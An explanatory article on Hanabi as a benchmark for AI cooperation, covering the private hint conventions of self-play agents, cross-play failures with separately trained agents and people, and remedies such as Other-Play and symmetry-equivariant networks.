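# Private conventions of self-play Hanabi agents and coordination with human partners

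## Hanabi, self-play and cross-play

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which everyone can see the other players' cards but not their own. The French designer Antoine Bauza published it in 2010, and it won the Spiel des Jahres, the German board game prize, in 2013. Since 2019, machine learning researchers have also used it to test cooperation. Programs can learn Hanabi by playing a very large number of games with copies of themselves, and those that do come close to the maximum score. They do so partly by giving hints meanings that only their copies share. The same programs often play badly with a separately trained program or with a person.

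### The rules for two players

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Both players take five cards and hold them facing outward. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack is worth a point, so the maximum score is 25.

On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player uses one of eight shared tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out the matching cards in the partner's hand. Bauza's rule sheet, *Hanabi*, requires this information to be complete, so a player who mentions green must indicate all the green cards. Discarding removes a card from the game and recovers one token, but the rules forbid it while all eight tokens are available. A player may play a card without knowing anything about it. If it is the next card of its colour,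 it joins the stack; otherwise it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. Completing a stack with a 5 also returns a token.

The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and each player has had one more turn.

Hints are scarce by design. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, count at most 29 in a game: eight at the start, four from completed stacks (the fifth ends the game) and 17 from discards. The team wants to play 25 cards, and fully identifying a card requires both its colour and its rank. One hint can cover several cards, but 29 hints are still too few to fully identify all 25. Discarding for more hints is risky because, for example, once both copies of the green 2 are discarded, no higher green card can score.

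Researchers score a game that ends on the third misplay in two ways. Under what Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) call strict scoring in *The Convention Gap*, the team gets zero. Under partial scoring, it keeps a point for every card it placed, so a pair that loses its last life with 18 points keeps all 18. The rule sheet gives no score for this case, only that the players "lose the game". Bard and colleagues take the published rules to mean zero, but note that much of the earlier research used partial scores. Their experiments suggested that the choice matters considerably when partners do not understand each other's signals, though it makes little difference when they do.

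### What a hint conveys

In a two-player version of a position that Bard and colleagues discuss, the yellow 1 is on the table and the red stack is empty. Bob holds a red 1 and another yellow 1, and none of his other cards is red. If Alice names the 1s, she points at both cards and Bob cannot tell which is still useful. So she names red and points only at the red 1.

The literal content of the hint, which the rules guarantee, is that this card is red and Bob's other four are not. Bob still doesn't know the card's rank. If he can see no other red card, his is equally likely to be any of the ten reds in the deck. Three of those are 1s, so the chance that he can play it is 3 in 10. A player who relied only on the literal content would wait.

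Most human partners would play the card. Alice can see it, and she would have had little reason to use a token on it unless Bob could play it now. Bob can also infer that she probably chose the colour over the rank because he holds another 1 that can no longer be played, so he learns about a card that Alice did not point at. Bard and colleagues observe that even first-time players signal playable cards and confidently play cards they know only in part.

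This inference can be wrong, however, because Alice might have been protecting the only red 5 from Bob's next discard. For Bob to tell the two purposes apart, he and Alice need a shared understanding of which card he would have discarded, and the rules do not specify that card.

### Conventions

David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969) gives a standard philosophical account of how people fill gaps like this. As *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises it, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that solves a coordination problem in a group. Two people who want to meet and do not care where have such a problem, because any place will do if both go there. The regularity is arbitrary because a different one would have worked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical treatments agree that conventions are "up to us" and are not fixed by human nature or the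 rest of the world. In Hanabi, a convention is a shared regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, and a different regularity could have worked as well.

Lewis's signalling game has the same structure on a smaller scale. A sender sees which of two states holds and sends one of two signals. A receiver sees only the signal and picks one of two acts, and both players win if the act fits the state. There are two perfect codes. In one, the first signal stands for the first state and the second signal for the second state, and in the other the meanings are swapped. If the sender uses one code and the receiver uses the other, they lose every round.

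Hanabi players have built much larger codes. The H-Group, an online community that began in February 2016, agrees on its conventions at the start of a game and writes them down, according to its *About* page. Its *The Beginner's Guide* takes about an hour to read, and its *learning path* has 25 levels. To distinguish hints to play a card from hints to protect one, the system fixes the next discard as the oldest card that no hint has touched, which players call the chop. The *Summary / Cheat Sheet* allows a protective hint only when it touches the chop. Any other ordinary hint means that one particular card is playable.

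One of the simplest H-Group rules is the Good Touch Principle, which is to give hints only about cards that the team will still play. Suppose Bob learns that one of his cards is a 1 while the yellow 1 is on the table, and he can see no other 1s. Two of the fourteen 1s he can't see are yellow, so from the hint alone the card is playable with probability 12/14, or about 86 per cent. If he can rely on Good Touch, he can rule out yellow and play the card safely. The principle also gives Alice a reason not to name the 1s in the earlier position, since that hint would include a yellow card that can no longer be played.

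The finesse is less direct, and it needs a third player. In the example in H-Group's *The Finesse*, the next red card the team needs is the 3, and Alice tells Cathy that one of her cards, a 4, is red. Bob sees that the 4 can't be played yet. Assuming that Alice hasn't made a mistake, somebody must hold the red 3. Bob sees no hinted red 3 in anyone else's hand, and none of his own hinted cards could be it, so he concludes that it is his leftmost unhinted card and plays that card blind. Because he does this straight after her hint, Cathy works out that her card is the red 4 and plays it. The team has played two cards using one hint token. If Bob doesn't know the convention and discards, Cathy goes on believing that she holds the red 3.

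A finesse depends partly on prior agreement. Bard and colleagues argue that players could reason their way to one without an established convention, because a helpful partner would have no other explanation for the hint. Bob could therefore infer that he has the red 3, but he needs a fixed position to know which card it is. H-Group uses the leftmost unhinted card, though another position would work if the whole table agreed on it. Even players who borrow from H-Group do not always end up with the same conventions. *Hanabi II* (2023), an MIT ESP class handout, introduces some of the group's ideas but includes a caution that its own convention is not exactly compatible with theirs.

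Other systems differ much more. In Referential Sieve, which a player called timotree invented in August 2021, a colour hint usually means that the card to the left of the one touched is playable. In the two-player example in *Intro to Referential Sieve*, Bob holds a blue 1 in his first position and a red 3 in his second. Alice names red and Bob plays the blue 1. If Bob had been following H-Group's rules, he would have taken the hint to mean that the red card itself was playable, played the 3 on an empty stack and lost a life.

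Sources differ on how much Hanabi players need to agree on beforehand. Bard and colleagues write that people who have agreed on little or nothing still do well together, though they did not measure this. *Tips hanabi*, a strategy guide on the gaming site Board Game Arena, says that a game in which people follow different conventions is "doomed to fail". Both can be true, because strangers who only assume that hints are meant to help have more in common than experts with incompatible conventions. Experienced players also depart from their own conventions. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, writes that anyone who follows existing conventions too rigidly will lose at the harder variants of the game.

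### Self-play and cross-play

A policy is a rule for choosing a player's next action based on what that player has seen. In self-play training, one learning process controls every seat and adjusts the policy to raise the team's average score. The agent's partner is therefore always a copy of the agent, and both attach the same meaning to each hint. A self-play score is the average score of such a team.

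Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. The runs may use the same algorithm and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as the network's starting weights and the order of the cards.

Researchers present the results as a matrix. Suppose three agents learn Lewis's signalling game in separate runs, and A and B happen to settle on one code while C settles on the reverse. With the row agent as sender and the column agent as receiver, the share of rounds they win is:

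| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. Let J(i, j) be the average score of agent i with agent j. For N agents, the self-play average is the sum of the J(i, i) divided by N, and the cross-play average is the sum of all the other cells divided by N(N − 1). Here the self-play average is 1 and the cross-play average is 2/6, or one third. The block of 1s in the top left corner shows that A and B share a convention, which can't be learned from the diagonal because all three agents have perfect scores there.

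For two-player Hanabi, Bard and colleagues filled in such a matrix with eleven agents and 1,000 games per cell. Ten agents came from separate runs of one learning algorithm, an actor-critic method called ACHA, and the eleventh was the best agent from a different algorithm, Rainbow. Every agent averaged 20 or more when paired with its own copy. Scores dropped sharply when different agents were paired, and some agents scored essentially zero with every partner except their own copy. A game scored zero if the pair lost all three lives, so an average near zero suggests that the pair did so in almost every game, though they may well have placed some cards first.

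Agents may also score well in cross-play only because they learned similar strategies. Bard and colleagues included only one Rainbow agent because separate Rainbow runs learned nearly identical strategies. They suspect this happened because the algorithm had almost no memory of earlier moves and so could express few strategies. Rainbow agents paired only with each other would presumably have scored well, but those scores would have been little evidence of how any of them would do with a different kind of partner.

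Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a separately trained partner at the first meeting, when the two sides have agreed beforehand only on the general learning method. They are not allowed to agree on a code or develop one through practice games.

### Why the Hanabi Challenge set two tasks

Programs that learned chess or Go by self-play did not have this difficulty with new opponents. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing policy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess or Go, equilibria are interchangeable, so a player can use their half of any equilibrium and lose nothing if the opponent is playing a different one. A program that finds one equilibrium therefore has a guaranteed worst case against any opponent. This guarantee does not hold in cooperative games. In the signalling game,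 both codes are equilibria, but two players who use different codes win nothing.

Bard and colleagues proposed two challenges modelled on the ways people play. The self-play challenge corresponds to regular partners who have settled their conventions through written guides or long experience of playing together. The learning process controls all the players, and the aim is the highest average score. One version limits training to 100 million turns to reward methods that learn quickly, and another allows unlimited computation.

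The second challenge, ad-hoc team play, tests how well an agent plays with unfamiliar partners. Bard and colleagues reason that good strategies are not unique, and that a high-scoring policy "is of little use if it must be followed exactly by teammates". They propose testing an agent with partners drawn from a pool it has never played with. Before each test game, the agent receives ten sample games that the partner played with copies of itself, which it could use to work out what the partner's hints mean. It then plays one game with that partner, and the testers reset its memory before the next. The sample games make this task somewhat easier than zero-shot coordination, which provides none. None of the learning agents in the 2019 experiments could use the samples, so the matrix shows only whether their conventions happened to match.

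The learned agents were also hard to combine with hand-written programs. Bard and colleagues paired ACHA agents with SmartBot, a rule-based program that assumes its partner follows SmartBot's own policy. SmartBot crashed because ACHA made moves that violated this assumption. Simple repairs stopped the crashes, but the pairs then scored zero.

Tests with people are hard to run well. Bard and colleagues list the difficulty of recruiting players, fatigue before there is enough data, and the habit among online players of abandoning a game once a perfect score is no longer possible. Many later studies therefore replace people with a human proxy, an agent that learns to imitate them. Fukushima and colleagues mention one benchmark, the AH2AC2 challenge, which builds its proxies from games on hanab.live, the site where H-Group plays. They also note that the site's community publishes a convention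 system and that their own sample of its games does not represent casual play. A proxy that learns from such games will tend to play by those players' conventions, which a beginner may not know.

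## How self-play agents come to signal in private codes

In the matrix that Bard and colleagues published, separately trained agents often fail when paired. A game with a single move is enough to explain how self-play causes these failures.

### Two conventions and a safe option

In an example from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, two players each choose one of three actions at the same moment, without communicating, and both receive the same payoff. With the actions named left, right and safe, the payoffs are:

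| | left | right | safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **left** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **right** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **safe** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair can earn at most 2, either by both going left or by both going right, and self-play training finds one of these solutions. Neither is better under the rules. Swapping the names left and right leaves the table unchanged, so the swap is a symmetry of the game.

In a large population of separately trained agents, about half will therefore go left and half right. Half of the pairs match and earn 2, and the other half earn −2, for an average of 0. Agents that always choose safe would earn 1 with any partner. Self-play does not produce this policy because an agent paired with its own copy earns 2 by going left and only 1 by playing safe. Other-Play and entropy regularization, two training changes designed for this problem, can lead both players to choose safe.

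### How a random start turns into a convention

A learner begins with random settings, so at the start it is slightly more likely to take some actions than others. Suppose it goes left with probability p, goes right with probability q, and otherwise plays safe. Its partner is a copy and does the same. Against that partner, the average payoffs are:

- left: 2p − 2q + (1 − p − q) = 1 + p − 3q
- right: 1 + q − 3p
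- safe: 1

Suppose the random start gives p = 0.35 and q = 0.30. Left then earns 0.45, right earns 0.25 and safe earns 1, so training first makes safe more likely. But it reduces right faster than left, because left earns 4(p − q) more. The partner's policy changes in the same way, so the ratio of p to q keeps growing. Once p is more than three times q, left also earns more than safe, and each further update makes left more attractive. If the updates are small and exact, any initial lead for left ends with both players always going left. Only an exact tie between left and right ends at safe, and the noise in real training can break such a tie.

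After that, neither player can do better by switching alone. A player who tries right while the other stays on left earns −2, and one who tries safe earns 1. The pair could move to right without loss only if both switched together, but ordinary trial and error changes one action at a time.

Bard and colleagues describe the same obstacle in Hanabi. A hint's meaning depends on every situation in which a player would give it, so a learner that tries a new use for a hint while its partner still reads it the old way will underrate the new use. A team can also get stuck without any working code, because players gain nothing by putting meaning into hints if their partners don't read any meaning into them. When Bard and colleagues ran one learner 50 times from independent starts in the two-player game, about a third of the runs scored below 15 points and no longer seemed to be improving.

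Hanabi also has many more conventions to choose from. Its five colours are interchangeable, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning has 120 relabelled versions with the same self-play score. Players must also settle which card in the hand a hint is about. Several choices can work well, although the positions aren't interchangeable, since some hold older cards than others.

### What Rainbow and ACHA learned

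Bard and colleagues ran ACHA, a general-purpose learner that adjusts its policy directly and has a memory of the game so far, 50 times. Their other general-purpose learner was Rainbow, an algorithm from research on Atari games that estimates the value of each action and picks the highest. In two-player self-play, the best Rainbow agent averaged 20.64 after 100 million turns of training, and the best ACHA agent averaged 22.73 after 20 billion. Both scored below the hand-written SmartBot, which averaged 22.99.

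Bard and colleagues worked out what the agents' hints meant by tabulating how often each action by one player led to each action by the other. In one ACHA run, the partner discarded its fourth card after 37 to 45 per cent of colour hints, whichever colour was named. After a hint about 1s it played its fifth and newest card 64 per cent of the time, and after a hint about 4s it played its fourth card 55 per cent of the time. In another run, the colour named indicated which card to play. Rank hints also marked different positions in different runs, although the runs had similar final scores. An agent from the first run, paired with one from the second, would often discard its fourth card when its partner meant it to play a card.

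Rainbow runs largely agreed with each other. In two of them, the partner played its newest card after 47 to 54 per cent of hints about 1s, 2s or 3s. Rainbow agents gave colour hints a quarter to a third as often as ACHA agents, and Bard and colleagues found no sign that particular colours had particular meanings. They suggest that the runs agree partly because the algorithm has a short memory and partly because every run learns from practically the same starting point. Rainbow acts almost at random at first, so nearly all its early games end with three lost lives and its value estimates sink towards zero. This second explanation is speculative, but it fits the one-move game, where different starts lead to different conventions.

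### The Bayesian Action Decoder

A hint can carry extra meaning only if the listener can infer which cards prompted it. Learning by trial and error interferes with this because the learner has to try random actions, which carry no information about anyone's cards. Two algorithms from 2018 and 2019 addressed this problem.

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add an imaginary third party that knows only what both players know: the cards on the table, the discards and the hints so far. From this it keeps a public belief, which gives the probability of each card that a player might hold. Before each turn the third party draws up a complete instruction sheet for the player about to move, with one action for every hand that player might be looking at. The player follows the line for the hand actually in view. Both players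 generate the sheet from a shared random seed, so the partner has it too. When the partner sees the action, it rules out every hand for which the sheet lists a different one:

P(hand | action) ∝ P(hand) if the sheet assigns that action to that hand, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the sheet has Alice name red if Bob's newest card is playable and discard if it isn't. She can name red as long as Bob holds a red card somewhere in his hand. When she does, Bob knows that his newest card is playable, even if that card is green. In the next training game the random seed may produce a sheet that uses blue instead, and Bob can read that too, so the team can try many codes without misreading any.

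The resulting agent averaged 24.174 in two-player games and reached the full 25 points in 58.6 per cent of them. It often used colour much as in the example. When one agent named red or yellow, the other played its newest card on its next turn more than 80 per cent of the time. When one named white or blue, the other discarded its newest card more than a quarter of the time. Foerster and colleagues point out that players usually know least about the card they drew last, so a single hint that makes it safe to play is very efficient. The agents also sometimes tried to play unplayable cards, apparently to tell their partner something. Foerster and colleagues estimated that conventions carried about 40 per cent of the information, by comparing the beliefs of a player who used only hints and card counts with those of a player who also read meaning into actions.

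A person who hears "red" thinks of their red cards, and could easily play one and lose a life. A second copy of the algorithm, trained separately, might do no better. All the strongest agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used two colours to mean "play your newest card", but there are ten possible pairs of colours and the rules give no pair an advantage. If separate runs chose their pair at random, two of them would agree only one time in ten. Misreadings are also serious under this method, because Bob rules some hands out completely, and his reasoning is valid only if Alice followed the same sheet of instructions that he has. If she followed another, he may rule out the hand he is actually holding.

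### The Simplified Action Decoder

Keeping the public belief takes a lot of computation and builds in knowledge of the game's rules. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a cheaper way around the same conflict. Their starting point was a common form of exploration in which a learner takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes its greedy action, the one it currently rates highest. With |U| available actions, the chance that a partner sees action u is

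P(u | hand) = (1 − ε) × [1 if u is the greedy action for that hand, else 0] + ε/|U|.

The last term is the same for every hand, so it makes it harder for the partner to infer anything from an action. Two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions. Suppose Alice's greedy policy is to name red exactly when Bob's newest card is playable, and Bob initially thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it is. With ε at 0.1, a red hint raises this to 98 per cent. With ε at 0.5 it rises to 88 per cent, and at 0.9 to only 52 per cent. At 1 the hint gives him no information, so he stays at 25 per cent. If Bob plays the card at 52 per cent, he loses a life almost half the time, so he may learn to ignore the hint before the code can form. Hu and Foerster were particularly concerned because their training ran many copies at once, some with high exploration rates. Rainbow had avoided the problem by cutting its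 exploration to zero very early.

In the Simplified Action Decoder, or SAD, each player produces two actions per turn during training: an exploratory action, which the game carries out, and a greedy action, which the partner receives as an extra input. In the example, Bob sees that Alice's greedy action was to name red, so he can be certain about his newest card even if a random draw made her discard instead. After training, the agents stop exploring and always take the greedy action, so they no longer need the extra input.

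SAD's self-play scores were about as high as those of the Bayesian Action Decoder. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured how well separately trained SAD agents played together. They trained twelve agents, using three random seeds for each of four network designs, and had every pair play 10,000 games. They did the same for SAD+AUX, a variant with the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of its own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. The table compares these averages with the earlier two-player results, which are the scores of each method's best agent.

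| Learner | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | one agent only, since runs learned nearly the same strategy |
| ACHA | 22.73 | sharp drop, near zero for some agents |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 24.17 (23.92 with strict scoring) | not part of the Bard matrix |
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD+AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 |

The auxiliary task raised the self-play average by only 0.12 points but the cross-play average by more than 15. Hu and colleagues think it helped because it pushes every agent to rely on what hints literally reveal and to act on confident predictions.

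Hu and colleagues also looked for the cause of individual failures by comparing the SAD agent that did best in cross-play with its worst partner. When one of them named a certain colour, it meant the other to discard its first card, but the other took this as an instruction to play its second card. The pair can lose a life each time this happens.

They also had 20 members of a board game club play with the SAD agent that Hu and Foerster had released. The agent scored 23.99 in self-play, averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, and averaged 9.15 with the club members. In 85 per cent of their games with the agent, the club members lost all three lives. These are partial scores, so strict scoring would make them lower.

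The problem also affects algorithms that aren't specialised for Hanabi. Forkel and colleagues cite reports of high self-play and very low cross-play scores for two standard algorithms, independent PPO and independent DQN, in Hanabi and in the cooking game Overcooked. These algorithms don't limit which convention a training run can settle on, and most conventions break a symmetry of the game.

### Why the same recipe works in chess and poker

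The one-move game can also show why self-play has been safer in two-player zero-sum games. In a zero-sum version with the same table, the column player loses whatever the row player gains. If the row player always goes left, the column player goes right and the row player gets −2. Mixing left and right evenly guarantees the row player only 0, while playing safe guarantees 1. The column player can hold the row player to 1 by mixing left and right evenly. Training that reaches an equilibrium therefore leads the row player to the safe action, whereas training in the cooperative version led the row player away from it.

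The worst-case guarantee holds in games like chess because the opponent's equilibrium strategy already does as much harm as possible. In a cooperative equilibrium, the partner's strategy already helps as much as it can, so a different partner can only match or lower the team's score.

MacQueen and Wright (2023) ask which games with more than two players keep some of this protection in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. They define a strategy's vulnerability as its score with the players it trained with, minus its lowest score when the others play differently. In the cooperative one-move game, always going left has a vulnerability of 2 − (−2) = 4, and playing safe has one of 0.

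Their guarantee covers games that nearly split into separate two-player contests, one for each pair of players, with a constant total payoff in each contest. They call a game that splits exactly a constant-sum polymatrix game. Two numbers describe how close a real game comes. Delta (δ) is the largest difference between a player's payoff in the real game and in the split version. Gamma (γ) is the most that a player could gain by changing strategy in one of the pairwise contests while the whole group is in equilibrium. The learners must also drive their regret to zero, where regret is how much better the best fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. With n such players,

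vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ.

MacQueen and Wright tested this on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a simplified game with eight cards. Delta averaged 0.009 and gamma 0.004 around the strategies that self-play found. The bound was between 1.9 and 3.1 times the measured vulnerability, and both were small, so strategies from separate runs could play one another without much loss.

They then tried a game they call Tiny Hanabi. Chance deals hand A or hand B with equal probability, and only one of three players sees it. That player sends one of two signals, and the other two each choose an action. Everyone gets 1 if both actions match the hand and 0 otherwise. Some of the 30 self-play runs settled on one code and some on its reverse. When players from different runs played together, the vulnerability was about 1, which is the whole payoff. The bound was also 1, and it came entirely from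 delta, which was 0.5. In the closest split version every outcome was worth 0.5, so nothing the players did affected the result. The main text reports that delta and gamma are both much higher than in poker, but the appendix puts gamma near zero.

The cooperative one-move game fits the same pattern. Its closest constant-sum version pays 0 everywhere, so delta is 2 and the bound is 4, which equals the vulnerability of going left. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, a large delta does not prove that self-play will fail. Tiny Hanabi is far smaller than the real game, so results from it support this account of the mechanism but don't show how large the effect should be in full Hanabi.

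### Is this specification gaming?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies a designer's stated objective but not the purpose behind it, so whether private codes count depends on that purpose. In the self-play challenge, a private code is a legitimate solution. The question arises only when people train an agent in self-play and then want it to play with strangers.

If a self-play agent is meant to play with people, there is some reason to call its private code gaming. Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest joint score, so it can raise the score by changing the partner to suit the agent. Training cannot change a human partner's habits, so part of what the agent learns is how to benefit from a partner that exists only in training.

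However, the agents did not exploit a flaw in the scoring. In standard examples of specification gaming, the measured reward stays high while the designer gets something unwanted, as when a program in a racing game collects bonus points and never finishes the race. Here the reward falls as soon as the partner changes. SAD's 2.52 in cross-play is an average of ordinary Hanabi scores, and anyone who tested cross-play would notice the failure.

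The scoring rule was also imperfect, but a rough comparison suggests that it affected scores much less than the choice of partner did. Foerster and colleagues trained their agent with partial scoring, and its average dropped by about a quarter of a point under strict scoring. SAD's average dropped by more than 21 points when a separately trained agent replaced its usual partner.

The term therefore fits only if the specification includes the training partner as well as the reward. More exactly, the reward was correct, but the agents learned to maximize it with the wrong partner. A more accurate scoring rule would have done little to improve SAD's performance with strangers. To improve it, designers have to change the partners an agent trains with, or limit how far training can adapt the two players to each other.

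## Other-Play and entropy regularization, which remove arbitrary choices

Suppose two designers who can't talk to each other each build a Hanabi agent, knowing that the two agents will play together. The first response to private codes is that neither designer should rely on a choice that the rules leave arbitrary, such as which colour means "play your newest card", because the other can't work out that choice from the rules.

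Hu and colleagues, who proposed Other-Play in 2020, illustrate the point with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but agents trained apart match only one time in nine and average 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one with a unique value, so two players who both look for a lever the other can also identify will choose it and score 0.9 every time.

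This works only if both designers reason in the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, note that an agent trained to do well with a population of ordinary self-play agents would pick among the nine levers at random, because its partners never pull the 0.9 lever and pulling it would earn nothing. The designers also have to ignore everything outside the rules, because Other-Play assumes that the players share no other knowledge. Without that restriction, friends who lose each other in New York can guess where to meet from what they both know about the city, and strangers at the levers might all choose one that happened to be painted gold.

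### Symmetries and the Other-Play objective

Turning the principle into a training method requires a definition of what a game leaves arbitrary. A cooperative game with hidden information consists of states, actions, observations, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A relabelling φ gives every state, action and observation a new name of the same kind, and no two get the same name. It is a symmetry if, for all states s and s′, joint actions a and observations o,

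- P(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = P(s′ | s, a)
- R(φ(s′), φ(a), φ(s)) = R(s′, a, s)
- O(φ(o) | φ(s), φ(a)) = O(o | s, a)

P gives the probability of the next state, R the reward and O the probability of an observation. Forkel and colleagues add that the relabelling must preserve the probabilities of the starting states. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 permutations of the five colours. Ranks can't be permuted, because each stack has to start with a 1 and the deck holds three 1s but only one 5 in each colour.

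A symmetry also relabels policies. After a relabelled history φ(τ), the policy φ(π) does the relabelled version of what π does after τ:

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ)

If φ swaps red and blue, and π names red to signal that the newest card is playable, then φ(π) names blue to signal the same thing. A policy π is symmetry-equivariant if φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ. Such a policy can still use colours, for instance by naming the colour of a playable card, because relabelling changes the card and the hint together.

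Self-play training maximizes J(π₁, π₂), the average score of two policies that adapt to each other. Other-Play maximizes

J_OP(π) = E[ J(φ₁(π₁), φ₂(π₂)) ]

where the average runs over two symmetries, φ₁ and φ₂, drawn independently and with equal probability. Relabelling both players in the same way never changes their score, so it is enough to relabel one of them and average J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In the one-move game with left, right and safe, the only nontrivial symmetry swaps left and right, so under Other-Play always going left averages 0 and always playing safe averages 1. If each player avoids safe with probability s, then J_OP = 1 − s², however s is split between left and right, because rounds in which both avoid safe average 0 and all others score 1. In self-play, the learner started out slightly more likely to choose left, and this grew into a convention because left scored more than right.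 Under Other-Play, with the same starting probabilities, left and right both score 0.35 and safe scores 1, so training moves towards safe, and the initial lead gives left no advantage over right.

Hu and colleagues also argue that two designers without shared labels could not agree on a better learning rule than Other-Play. An algorithm that works without labels is equally likely to produce any relabelled version of a policy, and J_OP is the average score over those versions. So if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than to use it too. This argument relies on the assumption that only one policy, up to relabelling, maximizes J_OP.

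### Other-Play in Hanabi

Other-Play takes little more to implement than ordinary self-play. At the start of each training game, each player draws a random permutation of the colours. The player's network receives every card and hint in the permuted colours, and the program translates the network's colour hints back to the original colours before carrying them out.

The Bayesian Action Decoder learned a code in which naming red or yellow meant "play your newest card". Suppose Alice's network uses this code and names red, and her permutation shows real green cards as red. The program translates her hint to green. Bob's permutation shows green as white, so his network receives a hint about white and may discard the card that Alice wanted him to play. Since Bob's permutation doesn't depend on Alice's, his network is equally likely to receive any of the five colours, and he reads the signal correctly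 only two times in five. Such a code is no longer worthwhile, so the agents stop using it during training. Naming the colour of a playable card still works, because Bob's permutation changes his card, the hint and the stacks on the table in the same way.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, with and without the auxiliary task, and again trained twelve agents for each version. They also calculated the cross-play average without the agent that did worst.

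| Learner | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

Other-Play lowered self-play scores by only 0.03 or 0.04. It raised cross-play scores by nearly 13 points on its own and by a little over 4 when added to the auxiliary task. The auxiliary task alone scored higher in cross-play than Other-Play alone, although it doesn't relabel anything, which suggests that colour codes were only part of the reason for poor cross-play.

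Among the SAD agents with Other-Play, those with the simplest network design cooperated almost perfectly with one another, and cross-play scores fell as the networks grew more complicated. Hu and colleagues found that their best agent of this kind mostly used colour hints to tell its partner to keep a card, or followed them with a rank hint to identify the card. They describe this as unusual among seasoned players but easy to understand. The agent's worst partner used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That convention is also arbitrary, but permuting the colours doesn't change it because it treats all five alike.

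Hu and colleagues also had people play with an Other-Play agent, and the people scored higher with it than with a self-play agent. The remaining results in this section come from trained agents playing one another.

### Building the symmetry into the network

Random permutations push an agent towards equivariance without guaranteeing it. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, enforce it through the network itself. Their method, which they call symmetrizing, runs a network ψ on several relabelled copies of the input x, translates each output back to the original labels, and averages the results:

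S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ over g in G of g⁻¹ψ(g x)

G is the set of relabellings, and |G| is its size. Relabelling the input only reorders the terms in the sum, so the output changes by the same relabelling. This requires G to be a group, which means, among other things, that applying two of its relabellings in a row gives a relabelling that is also in G.

Using all 120 colour permutations would take too much computation, so Muglich and colleagues tried a group of five rotations of the colours and a larger group that adds five reflections. They could apply either group to trained agents without further training. With the larger group, the cross-play score of SAD agents rose from 2.52 to 3.61, and that of agents trained by independent Q-learning, a simpler method, rose from 10.53 to 13.62. The score of Hu and colleagues' agents trained with Other-Play but without the auxiliary task rose from 15.32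 to 16.48, and the share of their games that ended with three lost lives fell from 30.8 to 24.6 per cent.

Symmetrizing an equivariant network does not change it. The Other-Play agents improved when symmetrized, so Muglich and colleagues conclude that training with permutations had not made them fully equivariant. The improvement closed little more than one point of the gap between self-play and cross-play, which was more than eight points.

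Averaging also makes an agent consistent but doesn't ensure that it plays sensibly. In the one-move game, symmetrizing an agent that always goes left produces one that goes left and right equally often, and two of those earn 0 on average, as the original agents did. Muglich and colleagues note the same danger in Hanabi, where averaging many very different policies produces nearly random play. This may be why SAD, whose codes are highly specialized, gained so little from averaging.

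### Several optimal policies

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the eight-point gap may come from the Other-Play objective itself, and that better training might not close it. Their main example is a two-round game with two levers. A pair gets 1 for pulling the same lever and −1 for pulling different ones, and before the second round each player learns what the other pulled.

The levers are interchangeable, so under Other-Play both players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their lever or both switch, and either way they match again. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Two repeaters or two switchers average 0.5, the highest average possible under Other-Play. But if a repeater and a switcher match in the first round, they always miss in the second, so their average is −0.5. If half the training runs produce repeaters and half produce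 switchers, cross-play averages 0.

Random relabelling doesn't remove this convention because each player keeps the same relabelling for the whole game. "The lever I pulled last time" refers to the same real lever under any relabelling, so the players can build on what happened in the first round. Hanabi offers many more opportunities for such conventions because the players share a long history in each game.

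Treutlein and colleagues define the label-free coordination game, in which each designer receives a copy of the same game with randomly assigned labels and runs a learning algorithm on it. The designers then translate the resulting policies back into the original labels, and the policies play together. The best algorithm is the one that gives the highest average score when everyone uses it. Other-Play is not optimal by this standard, because separate runs can find different policies that maximize its objective.

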